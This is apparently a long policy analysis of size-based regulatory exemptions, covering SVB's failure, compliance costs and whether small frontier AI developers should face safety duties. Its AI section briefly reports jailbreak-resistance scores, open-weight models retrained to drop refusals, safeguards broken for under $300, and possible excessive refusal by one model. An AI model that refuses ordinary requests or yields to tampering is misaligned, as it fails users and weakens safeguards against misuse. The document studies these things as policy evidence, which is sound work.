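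On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Its depositors knew one another and had a lot to lose, since about 94 percent of domestic deposits were uninsured, according to figures reproduced in Econbrowser's *SVB, SIFIs, Dodd-Frank, EGRRCPA, HQLA and the LCR*. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Washington Mutual's customers, by comparison, withdrew $19 billion over 16 days before the bank failed in 2008.

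California's regulator closed SVB on March 10. The failure was then the second-largest of any bank in US history, according to *The Collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*, a briefing for state legislators (Reidenbach, 2023). On March 12 the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed that weekend. The FDIC first estimated that SVB would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. Most of that paid for deposits above the insurance limit, and the law required the FDIC to recover that portion from other banks through a special charge.

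The guarantee therefore shifted a loss from SVB's depositors to banks that had no part in SVB's decisions. The $20 billion is the size of that shift, not the loss to the economy. The economic loss would have to include any disruption, and it could have been much larger if the run had spread.

### The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision

In an April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve blamed SVB's managers and board first. It also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and been slow to make it fix the ones they identified. The 2019 tiers and a change in supervisory policy, it found, had "impeded effective supervision".

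The best evidence for that finding is the delay in SVB's move to intensive supervision. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised its own threshold for such supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which postponed the move by at least three years. About eight people supervised the bank until early 2021, when a team of 20 began to take over. Planned supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required this.

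Under the old threshold, the larger team would probably have arrived before SVB bought most of its bonds. Instead, it inherited the top liquidity rating that supervisors gave the bank in May 2021, based on examination work from the previous autumn. The new team hesitated to contradict such a recent judgement.

Much of the review's other evidence concerns duties that did apply to SVB. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test from July 2022, and managers responded partly by making the test's assumptions easier. Supervisors treated the shortfall as an operational matter, though it broke a rule that called for immediate correction. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement on the bank's wider problems, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

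The reviewers had full access to the supervisory record, but the Federal Reserve acknowledged that they had only about six weeks and worked with the benefit of hindsight. It was also judging its own conduct. Michael Barr, the vice chair who ordered the review, had taken office in 2022, so the fourth finding put some of the blame on his predecessor's policies.

Critics accepted the first three findings more readily than the fourth. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, said that the 2018 law "had nothing to do with it", according to Reg Report's *2019 legislation called blameless in SVB, recent bank failures* (2023). American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* argued that the review should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises instead of deregulation. Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that SVB's condition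 was obvious from routine reports, without any stress test or liquidity ratio. Yet the Congressional Research Service (2023) worked out, from the total assets of the banks on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of 2022, that neither SVB nor Signature could have been on it.

Supervisors had enough information to act in 2022, as the critics say. But that answers the point about timing less well, because by then the bank already owned the bonds and was losing money on them.

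### Whether the stricter liquidity rule would have helped

Bill Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, quickly argued that SVB would have met the old liquidity rule. He first assumed that only the reduced version, which multiplies expected outflows by 70 percent, would have applied, but SVB had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, enough to bring it under the full rule. Greg Feldberg of Yale also estimated whether SVB would have met the rule, as did the Federal Reserve.

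| Estimate for the end of 2022 | Full rule | Reduced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson, first version | Not given | 150% |
| Nelson, revised | 75% or 101% | 107% or 144% |
| Feldberg | 75% | Not given |
| Federal Reserve | 91% | 103% |

Nelson's revised results depend on whether the expected outflow was $70 billion or $52 billion. The Federal Reserve's figures deserve the most weight because they use SVB's confidential monthly reports. They show that SVB was below 100 percent under the full rule in every month from March 2022 to February 2023, with a low of 73 percent in September 2022. If the rule had applied, SVB might have arranged its assets differently or cut its foreign exposure.

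Even if SVB had met the rule, it could not have covered the run. The Federal Reserve put the February shortfall at $14 billion, or about 17 percent, which implies a requirement of roughly $80 billion. Depositors withdrew or were about to withdraw $142 billion in two days. Russo, the Republican chief economist of a congressional committee, used Feldberg's lower estimate of outflows and calculated that SVB would have needed a ratio of 200 percent.

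Russo also estimated that a 100 percent ratio would have lowered SVB's risk of running out of liquid assets by less than one percentage point. This second argument is much weaker because it relies on a statistical model of the bank's past deposit growth, and even the model's stress scenario gives the actual run a probability of practically zero. Such a model is little help in estimating how a rule would change the chance of a run.

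Menzie Chinn, the economist who writes Econbrowser, objected to Nelson's assumption that 30 percent of uninsured deposits would leave in a month. In Nelson's first calculation, raising the figure to 46 percent would have put SVB below the requirement. Chinn thought the stricter rules might at least have made supervisors examine the bank more closely. Public disclosure might also have alerted depositors to the 73 percent ratio in the autumn of 2022. That could have forced SVB to raise money sooner, or it could have started the run sooner.

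The ratio also does not address the bank's main problem. Long-term government bonds count as liquid assets at their market price, so a bank can meet the rule while holding bonds that have lost much of their value. Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, attributes the failure to insufficient capital. The old capital rule would have helped only a little. It would have deducted $1.9 billion for losses on bonds that SVB classed as available for sale, lowering its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the requirement. SVB held most of its bonds in another class, whose losses the old rule did not count either.

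### Risk at other banks after 2018

Researchers cannot separate the effect of the law from those of bad management and a sharp rise in interest rates by studying one failure. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) compared 20 banks with $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, whose supervision the new threshold eased, with 71 banks that had $10 billion to $50 billion. After the law passed, quarterly growth in risk-weighted assets, a total that counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe bond, rose by about 2 percentage points at the larger banks relative to the smaller ones. Other measures, including the volatility of share prices, also pointed to more risk, while profits rose and compliance costs fell.

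Habibnia, Maasoumi and Shah (2026), in *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data*, reanalysed the same data and reproduced the result. But before the law, risk-weighted assets had grown by about 3 percent a quarter at the smaller banks and 1 percent at the larger ones. If unusually fast growth tends to fade, this gap in growth rates would have narrowed without any change in the law. When they accounted for earlier growth, the estimated effect fell to between roughly zero and 0.2 percentage points, depending on which of four statistical methods they used.

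That adjustment can itself mislead if the two groups had different long-run growth rates, and Habibnia and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They also attribute about 70 percent of the original effect to banks growing and the rest to a riskier mix of assets. Both groups received some relief in 2018, and the data end in March 2020, before SVB's fastest growth. The evidence that lighter supervision made mid-sized banks take more risk is therefore suggestive at best.

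### Changes to the tiers in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since moved mostly towards lighter rules. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve relaxed its test for rating a large bank "well managed", so that a bank no longer loses that status for a single moderate deficiency among its three ratings. Under the new test, SVB would have counted as well managed based on its August 2022 ratings.

In January 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested raising the thresholds in line with the size of the economy. That would raise them by about 42 percent, according to the Risk Quantum analysis *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, and the $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion. At the pace it grew in 2020 and 2021, SVB would have reached $142 billion about eight months after it reached $100 billion.

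In March 2026 regulators proposed tightening one rule. Banks with $100 billion to $700 billion in assets would have to include in their capital most unrealised gains and losses on bonds available for sale, phased in over five years (summarised in Orrick (2026)). This would reach more banks than the rule before 2019, which generally started at $250 billion. The OCC (2026), a federal bank regulator, estimates that the same package would modestly lower the total capital in the banking system. Former officials including Tarullo want the full liquidity rule to cover smaller banks than it does now, according to American Banker's *Former Fed officials*. American Banker also reported that Bowman has announced an outside analysis of SVB's failure.

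### Fast growth and public rescue

When a supervisory tier is based on past averages, a fast-growing firm enters it late. SVB had $113.8 billion in assets at the end of 2020, but its four-quarter average did not pass $100 billion until June 2021. The averaging delayed its entry by only some months, but the transition periods that followed were longer. SVB failed 21 months after crossing the line, with its first Federal Reserve stress test still a year away. bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* suggests testing banks in their first year in the tier, even when the others are not due for a test. Time to prepare helps a growing firm, but an SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth, which makes the transition years a bad time to suspend outside checks. Lawmakers in any field who measure size by last year's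 figures also have to choose between giving growing firms time to prepare and checking them right away.

SVB also shows that a firm can be too small to fall automatically under stricter supervision and still too dangerous to let fail in the ordinary way. It had less than a tenth of the assets of the largest US bank. The danger was that its uninsured depositors could all leave at once and that depositors at other banks might copy them. A standard indicator for smaller banks made SVB's funding look stable because it counted large uninsured accounts as core deposits. The largest banks, including those that had stayed under the strictest rules, paid most of the special charge that the FDIC collected for the rescue.

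## What compliance costs a small firm

Lawmakers defended most of these exemptions, including the one for mid-sized banks, by arguing that compliance costs too much. The cost is hard to establish even for auditor attestation, the duty that researchers have studied most closely. The auditor examines a company's controls together with its accounts and usually charges one fee for both. GAO explained in 2025 that the cost of the company's own staff and software is also hard to separate, because they do other work too.

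### Estimates for auditor attestation

In its 2026 proposal, the SEC set out estimates that range from $73,165 to about $800,000 a year.

| Source | Estimated cost | What it counts | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | $73,165 | Audit fees | Worth less than $300 million |
| Chaplinsky and colleagues | About $100,000 | Audit fees | Less than $1 billion in revenue |
| SEC, 2020 | $210,000 | Audit fees, staff, consultants and other costs | Less than $100 million in revenue |
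| GAO, 2025 | $219,000 | Rise in total audit fees in the first year | 98 companies that lost their exemption |
| SEC survey data cited by Chaplinsky and colleagues | $759,000 | All first-year costs | Listed companies in general |
| Lewis and White | About $800,000 | Audit fees, staff and consultants | Four to seven biotechnology companies new to attestation |

The estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The two lowest, both from 2017 papers, include only the auditor's bill. The two highest add staff and consultants, and they describe companies that were just starting to comply.

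The SEC's $210,000 estimate combines $110,000 in audit fees with $100,000 in other costs. For the audit fees, the SEC used fees from 2014 to 2017 to compare companies with less than $100 million in revenue that needed an attestation with those that did not. It attributed about a quarter of the total fee to the attestation. For the other costs, it used a survey of finance executives from the winter of 2008–09, more than ten years before the rule took effect. Their answers implied about $125,000, which the SEC lowered to $100,000 because ordinary audits had since come to require some of the same work.

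GAO's $219,000 is close to the SEC's total but covers only audit fees, not staff or consultants. It is the median rise in total audit fees, in the year of the change, among a random sample of companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median percentage rise was 13 percent. Together, the two medians imply a previous fee of very roughly $1.7 million, while the SEC's figures imply a total fee of about $440,000, so GAO's companies were evidently larger or more complicated than the SEC's.

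Companies often lose the exemption because they have grown, and growth also raises the cost of an ordinary audit. But growth does not seem to explain the whole increase in fees. GAO found that, after allowing for revenue, fees were 19 percent higher without the exemption. Fees rose by a median of $80,000 in the year before companies lost the exemption, when some paid their auditors to start early, and by another $47,000 in the year after. Because fees did not fall afterward, most of the extra fee probably recurs every year. GAO cautions that the results from its sample cannot be generalized to all listed companies.

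Set-up costs are easier to see in companies' own figures. Guaranty, which commented on the 2020 rule, reported spending about $240,000 and 2,340 hours of staff time in its first year of attestation, and expected to spend $40,000 a year after that. The highest figure other companies gave the SEC was $2 million or more, but it also covered other duties under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies that want an exemption have a reason to report high costs, so these letters are better evidence that costs vary than of what a typical company pays.

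For a company with less than $100 million in revenue, $210,000 is still the most useful single estimate because it includes staff time and doesn't treat the first year as typical. A particular company's true cost could easily be half or twice that.

### The burden by company size

RAND's figures for 2004 show how quickly total audit fees fall as a share of revenue as companies get larger.

| Company's market value | Median audit fee as a share of revenue |
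|---|---|
| Less than $75 million | 1.14% |
| $75 million to $250 million | 0.56% |
| $250 million to $500 million | 0.40% |
| $500 million to $700 million | 0.30% |
| $700 million to $1 billion | 0.25% |
| More than $1 billion | 0.13% |

Companies worth $700 million to $1 billion are about five times as large as those worth $75 million to $250 million, and they pay a little under half as much in fees per dollar of revenue. If the fee were entirely fixed, they would pay a fifth as much. Assuming revenue grows in line with market value, the earlier cost formula fits these two classes when about two-thirds of the smaller company's fee is fixed. This is a rough calculation, and the fees include the ordinary audit.

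Companies' internal costs follow a similar pattern in surveys by Protiviti, a consultancy. The SEC reports that companies with less than $100 million in revenue put their internal Sarbanes-Oxley costs at $282,900 for 2018. GAO reports that companies with more than $10 billion in revenue averaged about $1.8 million in the 2023 survey. The larger companies had at least a hundred times the revenue but about six times the cost.

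Revenue can be a misleading measure, though. The SEC calculated that $210,000 was 0.7 percent of median revenue at the companies it was about to exempt in 2020, but only 0.1 percent of their median market value. Opponents of the exemption used similar percentages to argue that the saving was trivial. The SEC replied that most of these companies were losing money and had to pay for compliance out of limited funds, which is a fair point about companies that struggle to raise money. But cost as a share of revenue can't be calculated for the 12 percent of companies that had no revenue.

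### What the 2007 simplification saved

In 2007 regulators replaced the audit standard for internal controls with one that dropped procedures they considered unnecessary, and the SEC gave managers guidance on their own assessments. An SEC staff study (2009) used the 2008–09 survey to compare costs before and after these changes. Among companies subject to both the management assessment and the attestation, the average total cost fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, or 19 percent. The part of the audit fee that executives attributed to internal controls fell from $821,000 to $652,000, and spending on consultants fell from $438,000 to $311,000.

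Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because companies get better at compliance with practice. The study partly controlled for this by comparing companies in their second year of attestation before the changes with companies in their second year afterwards. The later group had significantly lower costs, which suggests that the simplification itself helped. Costs for companies in their first year did not fall significantly.

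Small companies appear to have saved less. Among companies with a public float below $75 million that had an attestation, the average total cost fell from $769,000 to $690,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Few companies of that size had attestations, so the survey could have missed a real saving. A smaller saving would make sense, though, because a lighter standard mostly reduces the number of controls an auditor tests, and a small company has fewer controls to drop. It still has to document its procedures and hire an auditor.

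Companies in the survey that owed only a management assessment avoided the auditor's extra fee but still reported an average cost of $336,000 after the changes and a median of $162,000. Later evidence on the trend is mixed. The SEC cites signs that audit costs began rising again around 2010, while GAO found that costs in recent surveys had been roughly flat. One audit committee member told GAO that auditors' hours on controls at one company had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, although the standard had not changed.

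### The cost of all regulation together

Attestation is one duty, but politicians usually talk about the total burden of regulation. For years, many of them quoted *The Impact of Regulatory Costs on Small Firms*, a 2010 report by Nicole and Mark Crain for the US Small Business Administration. The Crains estimated that federal regulation cost $1.75 trillion in 2008, with a cost per employee of $10,585 at firms with fewer than 20 workers and $7,755 at firms with 500 or more.

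The Congressional Research Service and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, criticised how Crain and Crain had calculated the total cost of regulation. About 70 percent of it came from a comparison of countries. They estimated how national income varies with a World Bank index of regulatory quality, then calculated how much richer the United States would be with a better score. The index draws heavily on opinion surveys, and a country may score well because it is rich. The method also cannot identify which rules cause the supposed loss.

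The claim that regulation costs small firms 36 percent more per worker depends on how Crain and Crain divided environmental costs among firms. They put those costs at $4,101 per employee in the smallest firms and $883 in the largest, a difference greater than the whole gap in total costs. The disputed 70 percent cost less per employee at small firms, so it did not contribute to the gap.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of each firm's payroll that goes on compliance. It rates 19,636 job tasks in a US government database by how closely each relates to regulation, then combines the ratings with official wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces for 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.34 percent on a narrow definition and 3.33 percent on a broad one that includes tax work. The national total in 2014 was $239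 billion on the broad definition, or $289 billion including equipment.

The measure moves as expected when the law changes. It rose at credit card companies relative to other lenders after Congress restricted card fees in 2009. It fell at oil and gas producers after deregulation in 2005 and rose again after the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010.

Trebbi and colleagues found that the burden rises with firm size and then falls. On the narrow definition, compliance took about 1.1 percent of wages at the smallest firms and peaked at 1.67 percent at firms with around 500 employees. The share at mid-sized firms was about 18 percent higher than at the largest ones. At an average wage of $50,000, the smallest firms would spend $550 a year per employee and a firm of 500 would spend $835.

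The audit figures give the cost of a single duty at firms of different sizes, while the payroll figures add up all the duties that firms actually have. Small firms have fewer duties because of size-based exemptions, so both sets of figures can be right. To check whether weaker enforcement also explains the lower spending at small firms, Trebbi and colleagues sorted tasks by whether spending on them follows changes in agencies' rules or in their enforcement staff. Nearly all of the difference between the smallest and the mid-sized firms came from tasks where spending follows the rules. They found no sign that small firms spend less because inspectors overlook them.

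Fixed costs explain at least part of the decline above 500 employees. Specialists do almost three times as large a share of the compliance work at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50. A large firm can keep a full-time compliance officer busy, while a small one has to spread the work among people who know the rules less well.

Low spending at small firms is thus partly a result of exemptions, so it doesn't show that the duties they are exempt from would be cheap for them. The measure may also miss more of the cost at small firms, because it leaves out work bought from outside accountants and lawyers. A ten-person company is more likely to buy such help than to employ its own. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys that put outside advisers at only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, but those are averages for whole industries. They also checked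 14 million job advertisements and found that mid-sized firms ask for the most compliance skills, even within the same occupation. However, job advertisements don't cover paperwork that owners do themselves. The measure also leaves out firms that never opened because of the cost of getting started.

### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives small firms few exemptions. It has applied since May 25, 2018, to almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU. The main exemption excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping certain records, unless they handle personal data regularly, as most businesses do.

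*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after the law took effect. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

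Small suppliers lost business here regardless of how much they spent on compliance. A website owner can be liable for what a supplier does with visitors' data, so a well-known supplier may look safer. Estimates based on audit fees or payroll would leave out this loss. The loss was mostly temporary, though. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration were back to about their earlier levels, except in advertising, which regulators were scrutinizing most closely.

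In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a 2024 working paper, Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare how data storage and computing changed at EU firms and similar US firms after the GDPR took effect. Relative to the US firms, the EU firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their computing by 15 percent. A model of how firms combine data and computing would predict these cuts if the law had made data 20 percent more expensive on average.

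A 20 percent rise in the price of data works like a tax, because a firm with a tenth of the data pays about a tenth as much. It falls hardest on firms that depend on data, whatever their size. It also serves one purpose of the law, which was to make firms hold less personal data. The 26 percent figure may be too high if some European firms moved their data from this provider to another or to their own computers.

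*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, a 2022 working paper by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, reports the largest effects on very small producers. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of available apps to GDPR, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by half after the law took effect. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law lowered the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

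Many apps earn almost nothing, so even a few days of legal work can cost more than the app will ever bring in. Janssen and colleagues argue that losing such apps still matters because nobody can tell before launch which apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches also removes some future successes. That argument is sound, but the estimated size of the loss depends on their model. Their estimate of the exits also relies largely on timing, so it could include the effects of other changes in the app store in 2018. They also did not measure the benefit to privacy. If an app disappeared because its developer could not say what the app did with users' data, its removal may have been a good result of the law, as in Kaplow's model, where driving out harmful firms is part of the benefit.

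### Duties that scale and duties that do not

In the earlier cost formula, only the fixed cost F is a reason to exempt firms by size. The cost that grows with the firm, v·s, affects whether the duty is worth imposing at all. If harm also grows in proportion to size, a duty with no fixed cost is worth imposing either on every firm or on none.

Duties that require a firm to design something, such as the quality management system in the EU's AI Act, have the highest fixed costs. Much of this is a one-off expense, as Guaranty's first year shows. Delaying the duties only postpones the expense, though a firm that fails in the meantime never pays it. Templates and official guidance can lower the expense for every firm.

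Outside checks have a fixed cost every year because an auditor must understand the business before testing anything. Testing costs rise with the company's complexity, but slowly. In Protiviti's 2023 survey, internal costs averaged about $700,000 for companies with a single location and about $1.6 million for those with ten or more. Checking less often would lower the recurring cost more reliably than shortening the list of tests, a change that seems to have helped large companies most in 2007.

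Duties scale down well when the work arises case by case. A firm with few customers will have few requests for their data to answer, and a firm with no accidents will have none to report. The French labour rules also scale down fairly well, because their cost grows with the workforce. But if a firm must first build a system to detect accidents, the duty to report them also carries a fixed cost, which can be far higher than the cost of the reports.

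## Small developers with highly capable models

Most small AI companies build products on other firms' models and train nothing near the frontier, so a high fixed cost of compliance is a good reason to exempt them. The case for exemption is less clear for a few companies that have low revenue but plenty of money from investors and strong models of their own.

### Three low-revenue developers

DeepSeek's revenue was about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*. That was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, which implies about $7 million for that year. DeepSeek has raised far more from investors. In June 2026 it closed its first round of outside funding, worth over $7 billion, with a controlling share from its founder, Liang Wenfeng (Dina (2026),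 in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In October it raised $15 billion after twice increasing its target (Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*).

California's revenue test looks at the previous calendar year, so on its own revenue DeepSeek would have been in the lighter class in 2026 even with a model above the compute threshold. Its annualised revenue reached $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, later in 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Five months at that rate, added to the revenue up to July, would make about $487 million for the year. That is $13 million below California's $500 million limit, so DeepSeek could keep the lighter duties through 2027. A safety programme costing $1 million a year for ten years would use less than 0.1 percent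 of the money it raised in October.

Liang also founded a hedge fund, High-Flyer. California combines the revenue of companies under common control, so DeepSeek would be a large developer if he controls both businesses and together they earned more than $500 million.

DeepSeek may not meet the compute test at all. A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters a model uses at each step and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a model from December 2024, gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main training run took about

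6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. It then built R1 on V3, and Bommasani and colleagues listed R1 among the noteworthy frontier models of March 2025. A company could therefore reach the frontier, as experts described it at the time, while remaining far below both the revenue and the compute thresholds.

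DeepSeek later fell behind the leading developers. In April 2026 it had no model in the top ten for capability, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), though it released its V4 model soon afterwards.

Z.ai, also Chinese, and Mistral, from France, are in a similar position. Z.ai reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in its listing prospectus. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, and its revenue that year was below $500 million. Z.ai's GLM-5 model scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai published the score as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

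### Getting more from less computing

Capability depends less on spending than it once did, because developers have found several substitutes for training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute each substitute saves.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is probably the substitute for training compute that helps a follower most. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can cut training compute by up to about a factor of ten. At that upper limit, a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 from scratch. If the stronger model belongs to another company, the follower also did not pay to train it.

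A developer can also start a large model from a smaller trained one, which reduces training compute by 20 to 76 percent. Fine-tuning usually adds less general ability. Fine-tuning with 14.4 percent of the original training compute raises performance by about 2 percent, although it can help much more on a narrow task such as mathematics.

Developers can reduce training the most by giving the finished model more computing for each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos find that 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer usually lets a model match one trained with about 100 times as much computing. Suppose one developer uses 10^26 operations for training and 10^15 for each answer, while another uses 10^24 for training but needs 10^18 per answer to do as well. The second developer uses less computing in total until it has given about 100 million answers. The method therefore suits a developer with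 few users or a criminal with few questions.

These estimates are rough, but their direction is clear enough. Pistillo and Villalobos note that they come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, and computing can be traded between training and answering only within limits. Better training methods also reduce the computing needed to repeat what the leading developers have already done. If that amount halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in a little over three years.

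How far a developer trails the frontier is thus a poor measure of how dangerous its model is. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026 leading models passed capability thresholds that their developers judged too consequential for release without strong restrictions. A small developer's model that passes them a year later is just as capable. The delay helps if software companies use it to fix the vulnerabilities that such a model could find. It helps less against a biological weapon, because countries cannot defend against one with a software update.

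### Safety practice at large and small developers

The Future of Life Institute's index, now in its fourth edition, is the most detailed comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators for nine companies. A panel of seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades into a score on the US grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A.

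The table shows the overall scores and some of the evidence behind them. AIR-Bench is a set of 5,694 requests that a model should refuse. The virology test contains expert questions whose answers could help someone cause harm. The institute calls its figures refusals but treats lower ones as better, so they appear to show the share of questions a model failed to refuse.

| Company | Overall score | Published safety framework | Weights of its frontier model | AIR-Bench requests refused | Virology questions not refused |
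|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Closed | 86% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Closed | 93% | 84% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Closed | 77% | 99.5% |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Closed | Not available | Not available |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Released | 94% | 98% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | Closed | 86% | 99.5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Closed | 77% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | Released | 78% | 100% |
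| Mistral | 0.33 | No | Released | 40% | 100% |

The three small developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, average 0.56, compared with 1.63 for the other six. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for most of the large companies' lead, so size is a weaker predictor of the scores than it first appears. Z.ai scored slightly higher than Alibaba, one of the world's largest technology companies, and well above xAI.

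Much of the gap also reflects what companies publish. The institute relies mainly on public information and concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, although Z.ai did. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, which concerns policy views as much as safety.

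A small company may have published no framework only because no law required one. Chinese developers must carry out security assessments before release and file information with regulators, and outsiders may never see the results. This is only a limited defence of Z.ai and DeepSeek, because the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses risks such as help with biological weapons. It also found no published tests of dangerous abilities for either company's current model, or for Mistral's.

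Tests of the models themselves depend less on disclosure. Z.ai and DeepSeek together average 86 percent on AIR-Bench, slightly above the 84 percent average of the five large companies with results. Mistral's problems go beyond a lack of paperwork. It scored 40 percent on AIR-Bench and 0.47 out of 1 on HarmBench, which tests resistance to attempts to get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI scored 0.99 on HarmBench.

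Some of the other low scores may be due to how the tests work. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on a test of social bias that accepts only an exact answer from three choices. Guessing would score about 0.33, so the model may have put its answers in the wrong format. Without that test, its average on Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which combines five tests, rises from 0.67 to about 0.81.

High refusal rates can also mislead, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench. Z.ai's model scored poorly (0.46) on a HELM test that also checks whether a model answers harmless questions, so part of its high refusal rate may be excessive caution. Yet it refused hardly any of the dangerous virology questions. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that avoids AIR-Bench's weakness by scoring refusals of harmful requests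 together with answers to harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up when users try common tricks to get around them.

Size and safety are most closely linked in the companies' release policies. All three small developers let anyone download their frontier models' weights (the numbers that make a model work), while all six large companies keep theirs closed. According to the institute, none of the released models has safeguards that resist tampering. A criminal can retrain one until it no longer refuses harmful requests, so Z.ai's 94 percent applies only to the model as Z.ai supplies it. The developer also cannot withdraw a released model or see what people do with it.

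Whether a developer releases its model's weights may matter more here than its size, since a small company can keep its weights closed. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models also fared worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. But a small developer has a commercial reason to release its weights, because free downloads can win users without a large sales force or the computing power to serve them all.

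Large companies do not always have strong safeguards. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or computer attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of Google's and xAI's each broke for under $300. Google could afford better protection, so a duty based on ability to pay would also need to set a standard for safeguards to meet.

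### Risks at the largest developers

A revenue test does cover the companies with the most users and, usually, the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, some in runs that cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic publicly released a more protected successor, Fable 5, in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it.

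Models can also be dangerous before release, when only the developer's staff are using them. The institute found that only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use, and that OpenAI completed this testing only after a period of broad internal use. No comparable information exists for most small developers, but they are less likely to have an unreleased model that is more capable than everyone else's.

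The best-documented harms also come from large companies. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves, and the institute's reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated sexual images of minors. These cases support heavier duties for companies with large audiences. They are weak evidence that small developers are safer, because at the same rate of harm, a company with a hundred times as many users will have about a hundred times as many incidents. Reporters and lawyers also watch famous companies more closely. If someone misuses a downloaded model on a private computer, its developer may never learn of it, so the incident may go uncounted.

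A threshold based on the number of users, which Bommasani and colleagues mention as one possible measure, would reflect exposure to everyday harms better than one based on revenue. It would work well for a chatbot that only the developer can run, but a developer that releases its model's weights can count only downloads, not the people who use the copies. Even an accurate count would not reflect the danger that a single user with a harmful purpose could pose.

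### Compute as a substitute for revenue

Training compute seems a better basis for duties meant to prevent catastrophes, because it is linked to what a model can do. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute is correlated with capability and risk, that regulators can measure it early, and that outsiders can check it. They recommend using it as a first filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so the safeguards a developer needs should depend on what that scrutiny finds.

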